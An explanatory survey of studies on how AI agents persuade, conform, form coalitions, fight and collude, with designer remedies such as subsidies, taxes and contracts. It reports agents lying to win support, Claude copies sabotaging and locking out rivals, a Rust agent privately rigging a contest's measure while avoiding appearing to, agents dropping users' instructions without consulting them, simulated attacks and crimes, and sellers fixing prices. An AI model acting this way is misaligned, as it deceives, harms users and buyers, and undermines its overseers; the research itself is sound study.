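More suspicion helps a listener in the scout test but hurts it in the hidden profile. With the scouts, a listener that ignores any report contradicting everyone else's will mostly ignore lies, because the honest scouts outnumber the liar and have seen some of the same things. In a hidden profile, the same listener will ignore the fact the group needs, because only one agent knows it and the shared evidence points the other way. A more trusting listener is more likely to accept that fact, but also more likely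 to believe the lying scout.

Anthropic concludes that adjusting one overall level of trust can't fix both failures. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so the two skills are compatible. An agent could, for example, treat a report that contradicts another agent's observation differently from one that nobody else can confirm. The low scores on hidden profiles may also have a cause other than distrust, because the group votes the same wrong way if an agent never mentions its fact or drops it once the others seem to agree.

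If C tells B that A is unreliable, B may have no overlapping report to check the claim against. C can also mislead B without lying. If A completed four jobs out of five, C could mention only the one A failed to complete, and no honest report would contradict it.

### Arguments, apologies and lies

Duffy and colleagues compared several kinds of appeal in *Diplomacy*. They set up a position in which all six other players regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave the model playing Turkey one round of negotiation to improve those relationships using an assigned kind of appeal. They ran 20 games for each kind and repeated the experiment with different models as Turkey.

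Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which had little effect. A message disguised as an official command succeeded about as often as the best of the other methods, but shifted attitudes more than twice as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 were the most persuasive models.

Mistral Small played all six targets, so the ranking may reflect that model's particular weaknesses. Lying also had an advantage over honest argument because it let an agent promise anything. An honest agent had to rely on facts, and a country with six enemies may have had few in its favor.

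Each player rated the others on a five-step scale from enemy to ally, and any rating better than "enemy" counted as a success. The experiment didn't measure whether players who rated Turkey more favorably then moved their armies differently.

*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) examines whether persuading an agent also changes how it acts. After a persuasive conversation, agents behaved somewhat differently on coding and web research tasks than they did after a neutral one with the same number of turns. But the combinations of persona and tactic that changed the most opinions did not reliably produce the largest changes in behaviour. A recruiter therefore can't tell from an agent's agreement how much the agent will do for it.

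A recruiter can also appeal to an agent's own interests without offering it anything. In July 2026, agents in a test recruited others to a joint effort, partly by arguing that joining could no longer hurt the recruits' own scores.

### When a rival argues back

The *Diplomacy* experiment had one persuader, but C usually has to compete with A for B's support. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) covers both situations. Between 18 and 42 agents discussed a policy statement on a simulated social network for ten rounds. In some runs one agent argued for the statement unopposed, and in others a rival argued against it. After each round, the researchers measured every other agent's position on a scale from 0 to 1. They used 55 statements and four models from OpenAI and Google, for a total of 4,400 runs.

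With one persuader, average opinions generally moved towards the persuader's position. With two, they ended close to what the model would have said without any discussion, though the arguments still had an effect along the way. Among GPT-4o agents facing two persuaders, 58% started near neutral and swung back and forth, about three times the share with one persuader.

If that result carries over to recruitment, two equally active recruiters may put in much effort for little net change, and an agent's initial opinion may determine which one it joins. However, the researchers assigned initial opinions according to each agent's position in the network, so they couldn't fully separate the effects of opinion and position.

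Only 0.18% of the agents' messages expressed a reversal, and 12.4% a softening, so an operator who read them would have missed much of the change in the agents' views. Agents that passed on a persuader's message also seemed to influence others, though usually much less than the persuader did.

### The pull of a majority

An agent might also join a group simply because that group is already the largest. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, using groups of up to 1,000 copies of a model. Every agent started with one of two arbitrary options. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw what all the others had picked, then chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no group labels to favour, and the prompt didn't tell them to agree.

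Nine of the ten models they fitted followed the same formula closely:

P = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1]

P is the chance that an agent picks the first option. The lead, m, is the share of agents backing that option minus the share backing the other. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The "majority force", β, measures how strongly the model follows the crowd. If 60% of the group backs the first option, m is 0.2.

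| Majority force β | Chance that the next agent backs the first option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |

With a force of 1, agents roughly reproduce the existing split, so the lead doesn't grow. With a force of 3, the lead grows, and once 77% of the group backs an option, the next agent backs it 96% of the time. A group of 50 agents needs a force of about 2 to agree completely, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5, because larger groups contain more agents that might dissent.

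The majority force also tends to weaken as a group grows, which limits how many agents can agree. The limit was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. In another simulation, De Marzo and colleagues started with a group of 150 Llama agents and, whenever a group failed to agree, split it by opinion. The groups kept dividing until they were small enough to agree.

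Newer models have since replaced all of these. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) covers the version of the study that *Science Advances* published in August 2026, and quotes De Marzo calling the result "a basic ingredient" of coordination. Picking the more popular of two options is much easier than negotiating an agreement. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) had agents exchange messages to agree on a number, though none of them cared which number they chose. Groups often failed even when no member was trying to disrupt them, and larger groups did worse. Most failures happened because groups ran out of time or got stuck.

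### Influence or identical thinking?

Copies of one model can make the same choice without influencing each other. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 of them each created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". An observer who saw only the result might have concluded that one agent had persuaded the others.

The agents were responding to each other when they agreed on arbitrary options, although nobody had given them a reason to switch. Identical thinking can't fully explain their agreement. The formula gives an agent in an evenly split group an equal chance of picking either option. If the agents had ignored one another, the group would have stayed divided.

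When the choice is between real opinions, the model's own leaning matters too. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran a similar experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and added a term h for that leaning:

P = ½ × [tanh(β × (m + h)) + 1]

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2, a mild preference for the first opinion. In an evenly split group, an agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time. If 80% of the group holds the second, the agent picks the first only 17% of the time, and the group can stay with the second opinion despite its members' preference for the first. If h were above about 0.27, the preference would be strong enough to move the group to the first opinion.

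A committed minority can change a group's position, sometimes lastingly. In one experiment, researchers added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 Gemma 3 agents, then later removed them. On a question about how to classify people by sex or gender, 35 stubborn agents reversed the group's position, and it stayed reversed after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 had only a temporary effect. For some questions, a minority of less than 10% could be enough.

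These experiments probably make agents look easier to recruit than they are. The prompt gave each agent the others' opinions but not its own previous choice, so it had no side to be loyal to, and it lost nothing by switching.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, show that the role of chance depends on group size. Their agents met in random pairs and never saw the whole group. In each meeting, both agents chose one of two words, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. To study large groups, the researchers extracted a model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate the meetings.

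The table shows what happened when GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African". An agent with no history had almost no preference.

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group. Luck averages out as groups get larger, so the outcome then depends on how the model tends to react to its recent meetings. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Groups could also reverse an individual preference, as when single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

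The agents in these groups converge both because they influence one another and because they all react in the same way. Their identical reactions make a large group's result predictable before any agent has spoken. A recruiter that wins over a few early members might swing a group of 10, but in a group of 1,000 it would probably need a much larger lead or supporters who refused to switch. Groups that mix models may behave differently, but the studies of majorities by De Marzo and by Flint and colleagues tested only groups made up of copies of a single model.

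### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook gave agents far more freedom than any of these experiments did, letting them read one another's posts, reply, vote and join communities. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether this contact changed the agents. They compared each agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. Its writing moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day. Agents didn't move towards the style or subject of their own most popular posts either. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence". Their measure might miss an agent that changed its opinion but kept writing about the same subject.

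Agents rarely had real conversations in which they could persuade each other. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that over 40 days, 91.4% of post authors never returned to their own threads, and 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them. The agents responded much more readily to the platform, regularly downloading a checklist from it and carrying out the steps. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until the platform made it an explicit step.

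People were also behind much of the activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* estimates how much from the timing of posts, since agents running on their own wake up at regular intervals. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% posted so irregularly that a person was probably prompting them, and the rest were unclear. Irregular posting can have other causes, and the paper's main check on the method, which examines who returned after a 44-hour shutdown, is reported inconsistently. The paper says in one place that human-run agents came back first and in another that the scheduled ones did.

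A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to a recruitment drive. Its founding post announced that "63 Prophet seats remain", and the account behind it posted at irregular intervals. After the shutdown, the religion's share of posts fell from 0.51% to 0.18%, which suggests that it depended on people to keep it going. None of the six phenomena that drew the most attention began with a clearly autonomous agent.

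An apparent majority on the platform could also mislead agents that followed it, because one person might have been behind it. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) cites a security investigation that traced 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 people. Only about 185,000 agents posted or commented in the first eight months. In one early sample, four apparently coordinated accounts wrote nearly a third of the comments, almost all on a single day.

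Agents followed majorities in the laboratory but barely reacted to each other on Moltbook, probably because they were doing different things. A laboratory agent saw a complete list of the others' choices and had to answer at once, with little else to go on. A Moltbook agent had its own standing instructions, and nobody asked it to choose a side. Memory may also matter, but the sources disagree about whether Moltbook's agents had it. Li and colleagues list them as having memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say they kept none between sessions. If they kept none, a recruiter would have to persuade an agent again every session.

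## How do conflicts between artificial agents start and end?

A recruiter that can't persuade or pay an agent may still be able to threaten it. In *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors*, Axelrod (1995) simulated actors that demand "pay or else" to see whether blocs would form. The actors represent states and follow fixed rules, without reasoning about their actions.

### Pay or fight

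Ten actors form a ring, so each has two neighbours. Each starts with between 300 and 500 points of wealth. Every year the program picks three actors at random, one after another, and each may demand tribute from a weaker neighbour. The target then chooses:

- It can pay 250 points, or everything it has if it has less.
- It can fight, in which case each side loses a quarter of the other side's wealth.

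An actor demanding payment picks the target with the highest value of (W_A − W_T) / W_A × payment, where W_A is the demander's wealth and W_T is the target's. This favours a neighbour that is much weaker but still has something to take. The target fights only if it would lose less by fighting than by paying. At the end of the year, every actor gains 20 points.

In Axelrod's example, A has 500 points and demands tribute from B, which has 400. B would lose 250 by paying and 125 by fighting, so it fights. A loses 100 and collects nothing. The table continues the example, assuming that A repeats its demand every year and no other agent gets involved.

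| Year | A's wealth | B's wealth | Cost to B of fighting | Cost to B of paying | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 400 | 125 | 250 | Fights |
| 2 | 420 | 295 | 105 | 250 | Fights |
| 3 | 366 | 210 | 92 | 210 | Fights |
| 4 | 334 | 138 | 83 | 138 | Fights |
| 5 | 319 | 75 | 75 | 75 | Pays |

In Axelrod's model, actor A loses 261 points in four fights with actor B and collects only 75. A keeps demanding payment because B is weaker, without checking whether B would rather fight than pay. At the starting levels of wealth, every target would rather fight, so the first demand in any run starts a war that leaves both sides poorer. When Axelrod gave one actor a rule against making demands that the target would resist, that actor did much better than the others.

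### How blocs form and fall apart

Any two actors have a commitment to each other, which starts at 0%. It rises by 10 percentage points when one pays the other or when they fight on the same side, and falls by 10 when they fight on opposite sides. When a war breaks out, a third actor joins the side it is more committed to and contributes that percentage of its wealth. An actor can attack beyond its neighbours only if every actor in between joins it.

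Actor 5 built a bloc this way early in the first run. In year 9, it made a demand of actor 4, which fought. A year later actor 4 was weaker and paid, which created a 10% commitment between them. With actor 4's support, actor 5 could then reach actor 3, which also paid. By year 14 all three were fighting actor 2 together, which strengthened every commitment among them.

The process reinforces itself, because each war binds allies more tightly and removes any commitment they had to the other side. In the second run, actors had only weak ties to their neighbours in year 25, but by year 50 they had split into two blocs with no commitments between them. That run had no fights after year 200. A small initial tie can be enough to start a bloc. When Axelrod gave two neighbours a commitment of 10% and everyone else none, the pair became fully committed and both tended to prosper.

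Commitment can also ruin a strong actor by drawing it into another actor's quarrel. An actor's commitment to an ally is the percentage of its wealth that it puts into the ally's wars. In year 911 of the first run, actor 10 made a demand of actor 9 and set off a war involving the whole ring. Actor 5, the richest, had only a 10% commitment to actor 9. But fighting alongside actor 9 raised the commitment to 20%, which doubled the share of its wealth that actor 5 risked in the next war, later that year. Five more wars with the same sides followed between 915 and 918. The series of wars destroyed more than three-quarters of the ring's wealth.

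Only one of five runs had a collapse that large, and the same rules produced very different histories. Peace could last for centuries, but large wars kept returning in runs of up to 10,000 years.

A 2018 version of the model does settle down. It starts from the real defence agreements between countries in 1945, 1960, 1980 or 2007, and measures wealth by steel production. The agreements never change, and once one country has paid another, neither targets the other again. Many wars break out early, then a fixed hierarchy of payers and receivers forms and wealth grows steadily. The fixed agreements and the rule against repeat targeting probably explain the difference from Axelrod's ring, where commitments keep changing, so a war can always create the conditions for another.

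Alliances can also appear very suddenly. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) models groups of apes or early humans in which random pairs clash and bystanders may help. By default, a bystander notices half of all clashes and has a 5% chance of helping someone it has no feelings about. Individuals that fight on the same side come to like each other more, opponents come to like each other less, and these feelings fade with time.

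A side's size matters more than its ability in these fights, because its strength is its members' average ability multiplied by the square of their number. Two allies with an ability of 5 have a strength of 20, so they beat a lone fighter with an ability of 10 two times out of three. When Gavrilets and colleagues increased the size of the group, or the chance of noticing a clash, little changed until a threshold, where the group abruptly went from having no alliances to having at least one whose members always supported each other. Presumably, goodwill below the threshold fades before two individuals fight together again, while above it help leads to more help faster than the goodwill can fade. If groups of artificial agents work the same way, an operator could add agents for a long time without seeing any blocs, and then see one form almost at once.

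### Three copies with different instructions

In these models, actors clash because the rules tell them to. Anthropic ran an experiment in which nobody told the agents to fight. Three copies of one Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same piece of software, which was in the language Python, in a different language. Only one of them could succeed. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours, ran this 120 times for each model, and sorted the runs by how they ended:

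- **Force:** one agent shut the others out of the system.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up and refused to escalate.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to resolve the conflict.
- **Not settled:** the conflict never reached any of these endings.

Every model soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose and began sabotaging their work while protecting its own. How the conflicts ended varied widely by model. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

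In some of Mythos 5's runs, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done, so the truce figure is a poor measure of how peacefully the model behaved before the conflict ended. Anthropic notes that the most capable models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively, and that greater capability lets a model take forceful action more quickly.

The agents wrongly believed each other to be hostile, an understandable mistake because an agent that finds its work undone sees the same thing whether the other agent is hostile or just following orders. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

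Even after the agents recognize the misunderstanding, their instructions still conflict, because the software can't end up in three languages. A truce therefore requires at least two agents to stop following their instructions, or all of them to wait for a human. This may be easier for copies of one model than for different models, because if one copy is ready to make peace after an hour, the other two probably are as well. The 98% figure could be much lower for three agents built by different companies, which this experiment didn't test.

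### Settling it with a contest

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents chose a winner themselves by holding a tournament to see which language performed best. The agents working in Go and TypeScript then conceded the software to the one working in Rust.

The Rust agent had helped to set the terms of the contest. A contest on performance suited it because programs written in Rust usually run fast. Rust might have lost a contest on something else, such as how easily the existing staff could maintain the code. In its private reasoning, the agent described the proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and noted that Rust would probably win. It also warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It looked for measures that seemed neutral enough for the others to accept but still favoured Rust.

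Here one of the competitors used the third method of recruitment from the three-agent job, changing the scoring rule. The losers accepted the result although nothing enforced it, whereas many language-model agents don't keep their promises. It also ended the sabotage. But the two losing agents gave up what their users had asked for, under rules that a rival had proposed, when they could have consulted the users. Agents that want to settle a dispute fairly would do better to agree on the measure before any of them knows which one it favours, though here the Rust agent could guess from the start.

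### Too little to go round

Two studies tested shortage, which seems a more obvious cause of conflict than clashing instructions. In both, the designers built in much of what looks like conflict.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven very small language models compete for a resource that only a limited number could use at once. The limit ranged from one to six. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. Agents that tried to use it gained a point if demand stayed within the limit and lost one if demand exceeded it. The scoring was reversed for agents that held back.

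Each model predicted the next round's demand from recent totals. Some agents tended to act on their model's prediction and others to do the opposite, and they adjusted this tendency over time. In one version, a separate program grouped agents with similar tendencies into "tribes", and moved an agent when its loyalty to its tribe fell too low. The agents usually ended up in two opposing tribes of three, with one agent on its own.

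The tribes reduced overload when the resource was scarce, by about 12 percentage points when it had room for only two agents. Johnson explains that without tribes, all seven agents may act alike, while a tribe limits the number acting together to three or four. When the resource had room for more than about half the agents, tribes made overload slightly worse.

Johnson compares the result to *Lord of the Flies* and stresses that some agents profited while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one user, it was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents in the tribe that followed the forecasts won 84.2% of the time. An agent can win an overloaded round only by staying away from the resource, so at least nine-tenths of this "dominant" tribe's wins must have come that way. The agents couldn't attack, threaten or talk to each other. Johnson acknowledges that an added layer of code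 produced the tribes, and that it is an open question whether such agents would form groups by themselves.

The claim in the title has a similar weakness. When the resource was scarce, the simplest agents caused the least overload, but Johnson had set them to use the resource with a probability equal to the limit divided by the number of agents. The more sophisticated agents never had this very useful information.

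In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a well-known simulation from the 1990s. The agents used energy whether they moved or stayed still, and died when it ran out. They could share energy with others or attack, killing them and taking their energy. In the hardest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere.

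| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is for the ordinary prompt, which doesn't mention a game. Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, and the published averages and spreads also fit six trials per condition. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary prompt, and in one of six when the prompt included a sentence saying it was a player in a simulation game. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the difference as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, but six trials are too few to support that.

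The prompt also told agents that they could "attack and kill other agents" to get their energy, so they didn't have to come up with the idea themselves. But five of the eight models never attacked under the same prompt and shortage. Attacking offered little benefit, since 20 extra units of energy would keep an agent alive for at most 20 more steps. One agent decided to attack partly because the other hadn't answered its message. In a larger simulation with plenty of food, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked occasionally, so shortage was neither necessary nor sufficient for violence.

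### Five simulated towns

The company Emergence AI gave agents much more freedom. Its *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes five simulated towns that ran for 15 days in 2026, each with ten agents in the same ten roles. The agents could talk, vote, make laws and trade, but they could also punch, steal and set fire to buildings. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mix of all four.

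| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |

In the towns, agents die when their energy runs out or when the others vote to remove them. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, examined the logs and concluded that the deaths appear to come from lost energy. They also found that crime had given the criminals nothing of value. Violence does not seem to have destroyed the Grok town, since the town with the most crime lost no agents and the GPT-5-mini town died out with almost no crime.

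The agents' instructions in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) encouraged some conflict. According to the prompts, agents needed "influence" and could gain it by punching or intimidating others, although the next sentence described physical violence as criminal. An agent called Anchor was titled conflict mediator, but its role was to "manufacture productive conflict" by means that included physical confrontations.

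Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from the published material and ran it with a newer Grok model. All three helped design the rule-enforcement system that the study recommends, so they have an interest in showing that agents need it. In their second study, Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes. Removing the influence that agents gained from crime made no clear difference, which suggests that the role mattered more than the reward. Punishing Anchor didn't help either. After half of all sanctions in a later study, the punished agent committed another crime within about one simulated hour.

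The role can't explain everything, because its effect depended on the model. Anchor ran on Gemini in the original mixed town, where it committed 3 of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents. Two other Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of them. Their roles were to manage resources and analyse behaviour.

Emergence AI also thinks that conflict spreads from one agent to the next. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil says that when one agent commits a crime, "that cascades", just as a hug leads to more hugs. The company points out that Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but none in their own. The difference is 3 crimes in 8,168 actions, in one run. Grok agents, by contrast, broke the rules more often in their own town (4.6% of their actions) than in the mixed one (0.4%). Part of that gap may be due to Anchor, which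 ran on Grok in one town and on Gemini in the other.

The rebuilt town offers some evidence against a cascade. In one set of runs, Anchor could attack freely while the program blocked attacks by agents from two other organisations. Those agents suffered 32 crimes, but tried to attack Anchor's organisation only 5 times, compared with 6 when Anchor was blocked too. But they knew from their prompt that the program would refuse such attempts, so they may have seen no point in trying.

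Crime in the mixed town stopped rising after seven agents had died. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but the deaths are a simpler explanation. Both Claude agents were among the three survivors, so at least one of the two main offenders had died.

### Which causes did the designers build in?

| Study | Supplied by the designers | Left to the agents |
|---|---|---|
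| Tribute model | The demands and every rule for answering them | Nothing |
| Conflicting instructions | Goals that only one agent could meet | Assuming hostility, escalating, making peace |
| Tribes | The shortage and the grouping rule | Forecasts of demand |
| Sugarscape | The shortage and the option to kill | Whether to attack, share or do neither |
| Simulated towns | The need for energy, and a role that called for conflict | Whom to attack and how often |

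Researchers created the shortages and incompatible instructions in all of these studies, so they can't show how often such situations would arise in practice. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired its experiment, which makes clashing instructions the most realistic of the causes. Clashing instructions are also easy to produce by accident, since two people who share a system can each give an agent a reasonable order without knowing about the other's.

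Anthropic's agents mistakenly believed that the others were hostile, though nobody had told them so. The designers had only withheld the information that would have corrected the mistake. A researcher could easily test the effect of this belief by repeating the experiment and telling each agent at the start that two others have orders to use different languages. If the sabotage disappeared, a short notice would prevent most such conflicts. If the agents still sabotaged each other, the conflicting instructions would be enough to cause the conflict, and someone would have to decide between the users.

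## How can a designer hold a coalition together or stop one forming?

An operator who wants agents to work together can change how much they earn if they stay or leave. The three-agent job has an empty core, so however the reward is split, some pair can earn more by leaving. The operator can pay the agents to stay, tax those that leave, or let them sign contracts with each other.

### Paying agents to stay

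*The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest outside payment that removes every group's reason to leave. The operator gives it to the whole coalition, and only if nobody leaves. For the three-agent job, it is 50 points. The coalition then has 150 points to share, so each agent gets 50, and any two together have the 100 they could earn without the third.

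The same reasoning works for any number of interchangeable agents. If any k out of n agents can win a prize, the operator must ensure that each agent gets 1/k of it, so the cost is the prize multiplied by (n/k − 1).

| Agents | Number needed to win | Cost, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% |
| 101 | 51 | 98% |

A coalition needs no subsidy to stay stable if its job requires every agent, because each agent has a veto. An operator may therefore save most of the subsidy by redesigning the job to require more of the agents.

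The subsidy can be much larger when some groups matter more than others. Suppose there are seven agents, and seven particular trios of them can each win 100 points. Each agent belongs to three trios, and any two trios share one member. Every trio must hold at least 100 points. Adding up the seven trios' minimums gives 700 points but counts each agent three times, so the total must be at least 233. The subsidy is 133 points, compared with 75 if any four of the seven could win.

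Bachrach and colleagues prove that the subsidy is at most √n − 1 times what all the agents earn together, provided that separate groups never lose by merging. With 100 agents, that limit is nine times their joint earnings. If the agents are also interchangeable, the subsidy never exceeds those earnings. (The theorem as printed allows twice as much, but its proof establishes the lower limit.)

The smallest subsidy that keeps a coalition stable can be hard to compute. In voting games where agents' weights can be very large numbers, deciding whether a given subsidy is enough is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every game. The problem is easy when the weights are small, and a program can always get within any chosen percentage of the right answer reasonably quickly. A simple rule also never pays out more than twice the smallest stable total. It pays each agent the prize times its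 votes divided by the number needed to win, up to the full prize. In the parliament with 49, 49 and 2 seats, where 50 of the 100 seats are enough to govern, each seat earns its party 2 points of a 100-point prize. The parties get 98, 98 and 4, a total of 200, while the smallest stable total is 150.

An operator may have to pay an agent it doesn't want in the coalition. Suppose it wants A and B to work together without C, and the prize is 100 points. If it pays only A and B, each must get 100 points, because C has nothing and would accept almost any deal with either of them. This costs the operator 100 points on top of the prize. If it also pays C 50 points to stay out, A and B need only 50 each, and the extra cost falls to 50.

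### Taxing agents that leave

The operator has to pay a subsidy every time the agents do the job, whereas a tax on leaving may cost nothing because the threat of it can be enough. In *Taxation and Stability in Cooperative Games*, Zick, Polukarov and Jennings (2013) look for the smallest cuts in breakaway groups' earnings that would make some division of the agents' joint earnings stable. The best taxes never reduce what all the agents earn together.

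At least two policies work for the three-agent job:

- The operator takes 33⅓ points from any pair that leaves. A pair then keeps about 67, so an equal three-way split is stable.
- The operator takes all 100 points from one particular pair, say B and C. Nobody can then earn anything without A, and the only stable division gives A everything.

The possible taxes total 100 points under both policies, so the two are equally light by this measure. But an operator that cares only about stability could choose the second and give one agent the whole reward.

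For interchangeable agents, the best tax on a group that leaves is what the group would earn alone minus its share, in proportion to its size, of what all the agents earn together. If any group of three or more out of five agents earns 100 points, the tax is 40 points for a group of three and 20 for a group of four. Smaller groups earn nothing alone, so they need no tax.

Zick and colleagues cite a proof by Bejan and Gómez that, when each agent is taxed separately for leaving, the smallest total tax that holds the coalition together equals the cost of stability, which is the smallest subsidy that would do the same. In the three-agent job, a tax of 16⅔ points on each agent that leaves is enough, and the three taxes add up to 50. Excluding agents at random would also work. If each agent that left had an 18% chance of losing access to the job, both members of a pair would keep their access about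 two-thirds of the time and could expect about 67 points between them.

To set a subsidy or tax exactly, the operator must know what each group could earn by leaving, and 20 agents can form more than a million groups. *Learning Cooperative Games* (2015) proves that an operator can use the observed earnings of only some groups if it accepts payments that are probably rather than certainly stable. A tax also requires power over the agents after they leave, so the operator can't collect it if B and C can take the job to another platform.

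### Contracts between the agents

Agents can also set penalties for themselves. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents sign contracts that transfer reward between them depending on what they do. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if every other agent accepts. Agents can't break a contract, because it leaves them free to choose any action and the game then transfers the agreed reward.

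The main example is a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives A's reward and then B's.

| What they do | No contract | A defector pays a cooperator 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

With the contract, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both want to sign because each would get −1 with it and −2 without it.

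Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts produce the highest possible total reward in any equilibrium where agents act in their own interest at every stage, provided the agents can observe the whole game and have a wide enough choice of contracts. The system enforcing a contract must also be able to tell who broke it. This generally requires seeing every agent's actions, though sometimes the result alone shows who was responsible.

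The proposer keeps the entire gain. In the example, A could demand a signing payment of 1 point, which would leave A with 0 and B with −2, the same as B would get without a contract. The theorem fails if several agents can make proposals, because an agent can use its own contract to strengthen its position before another makes an offer. Separate offers also undermined cooperation in Jackson and Wilkie's model.

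In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts solved the prisoner's dilemma and usually helped in more complicated games. In one of these games, an ambulance loses 100 points for every time step it is stuck behind cars that lose only 1 point each, so it gains by giving them some of its points to let it pass. Ordinary training did badly in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because the agents had to judge contracts before learning how everyone would behave under them. Agents did better when they first practised under random contracts and then learned which ones to propose and accept. The researchers had written the range of possible contracts for each game by hand, so they already knew roughly which behaviour needed a reward.

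| Method | What the designer must know | What the designer must enforce | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | What each group could earn by leaving | Payment only if everyone stays | The designer |
| Tax on leaving | What each group could earn, and who has left | Collection from agents that leave | Nobody, if the threat works |
| Contract | Which actions matter, and who took them | The transfers that the agents agreed | The agents |

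### Why sellers kept prices high without talking

Sometimes the operator wants to prevent a coalition, as when sellers agree to keep prices high at their buyers' expense. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market where each had the same wholesale cost, set its own price and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

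The agents still colluded when Anthropic removed every direct channel between them, matching one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, since fierce competition can also drive sellers to the same price. Anthropic doesn't give the prices, so we can't tell how much the buyers lost.

Other experiments do report prices, and show why sellers may not need to talk to keep prices high. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four language-model sellers could see the last 20 rounds of prices but could not communicate. Each would earn 0.08 per round under normal competition and 0.20 if all four charged the price that maximised their joint profit. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others kept theirs unchanged would earn 0.34, but only until they responded.

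The seller therefore gains 0.14 once from the price cut, then loses 0.12 in every later round if the others start competing. Keeping the price high is better for a seller that values the next round's profit at least a little over half as much as this round's. Because prices are visible, the sellers can find a common level and notice when someone undercuts it, so they don't need a private channel.

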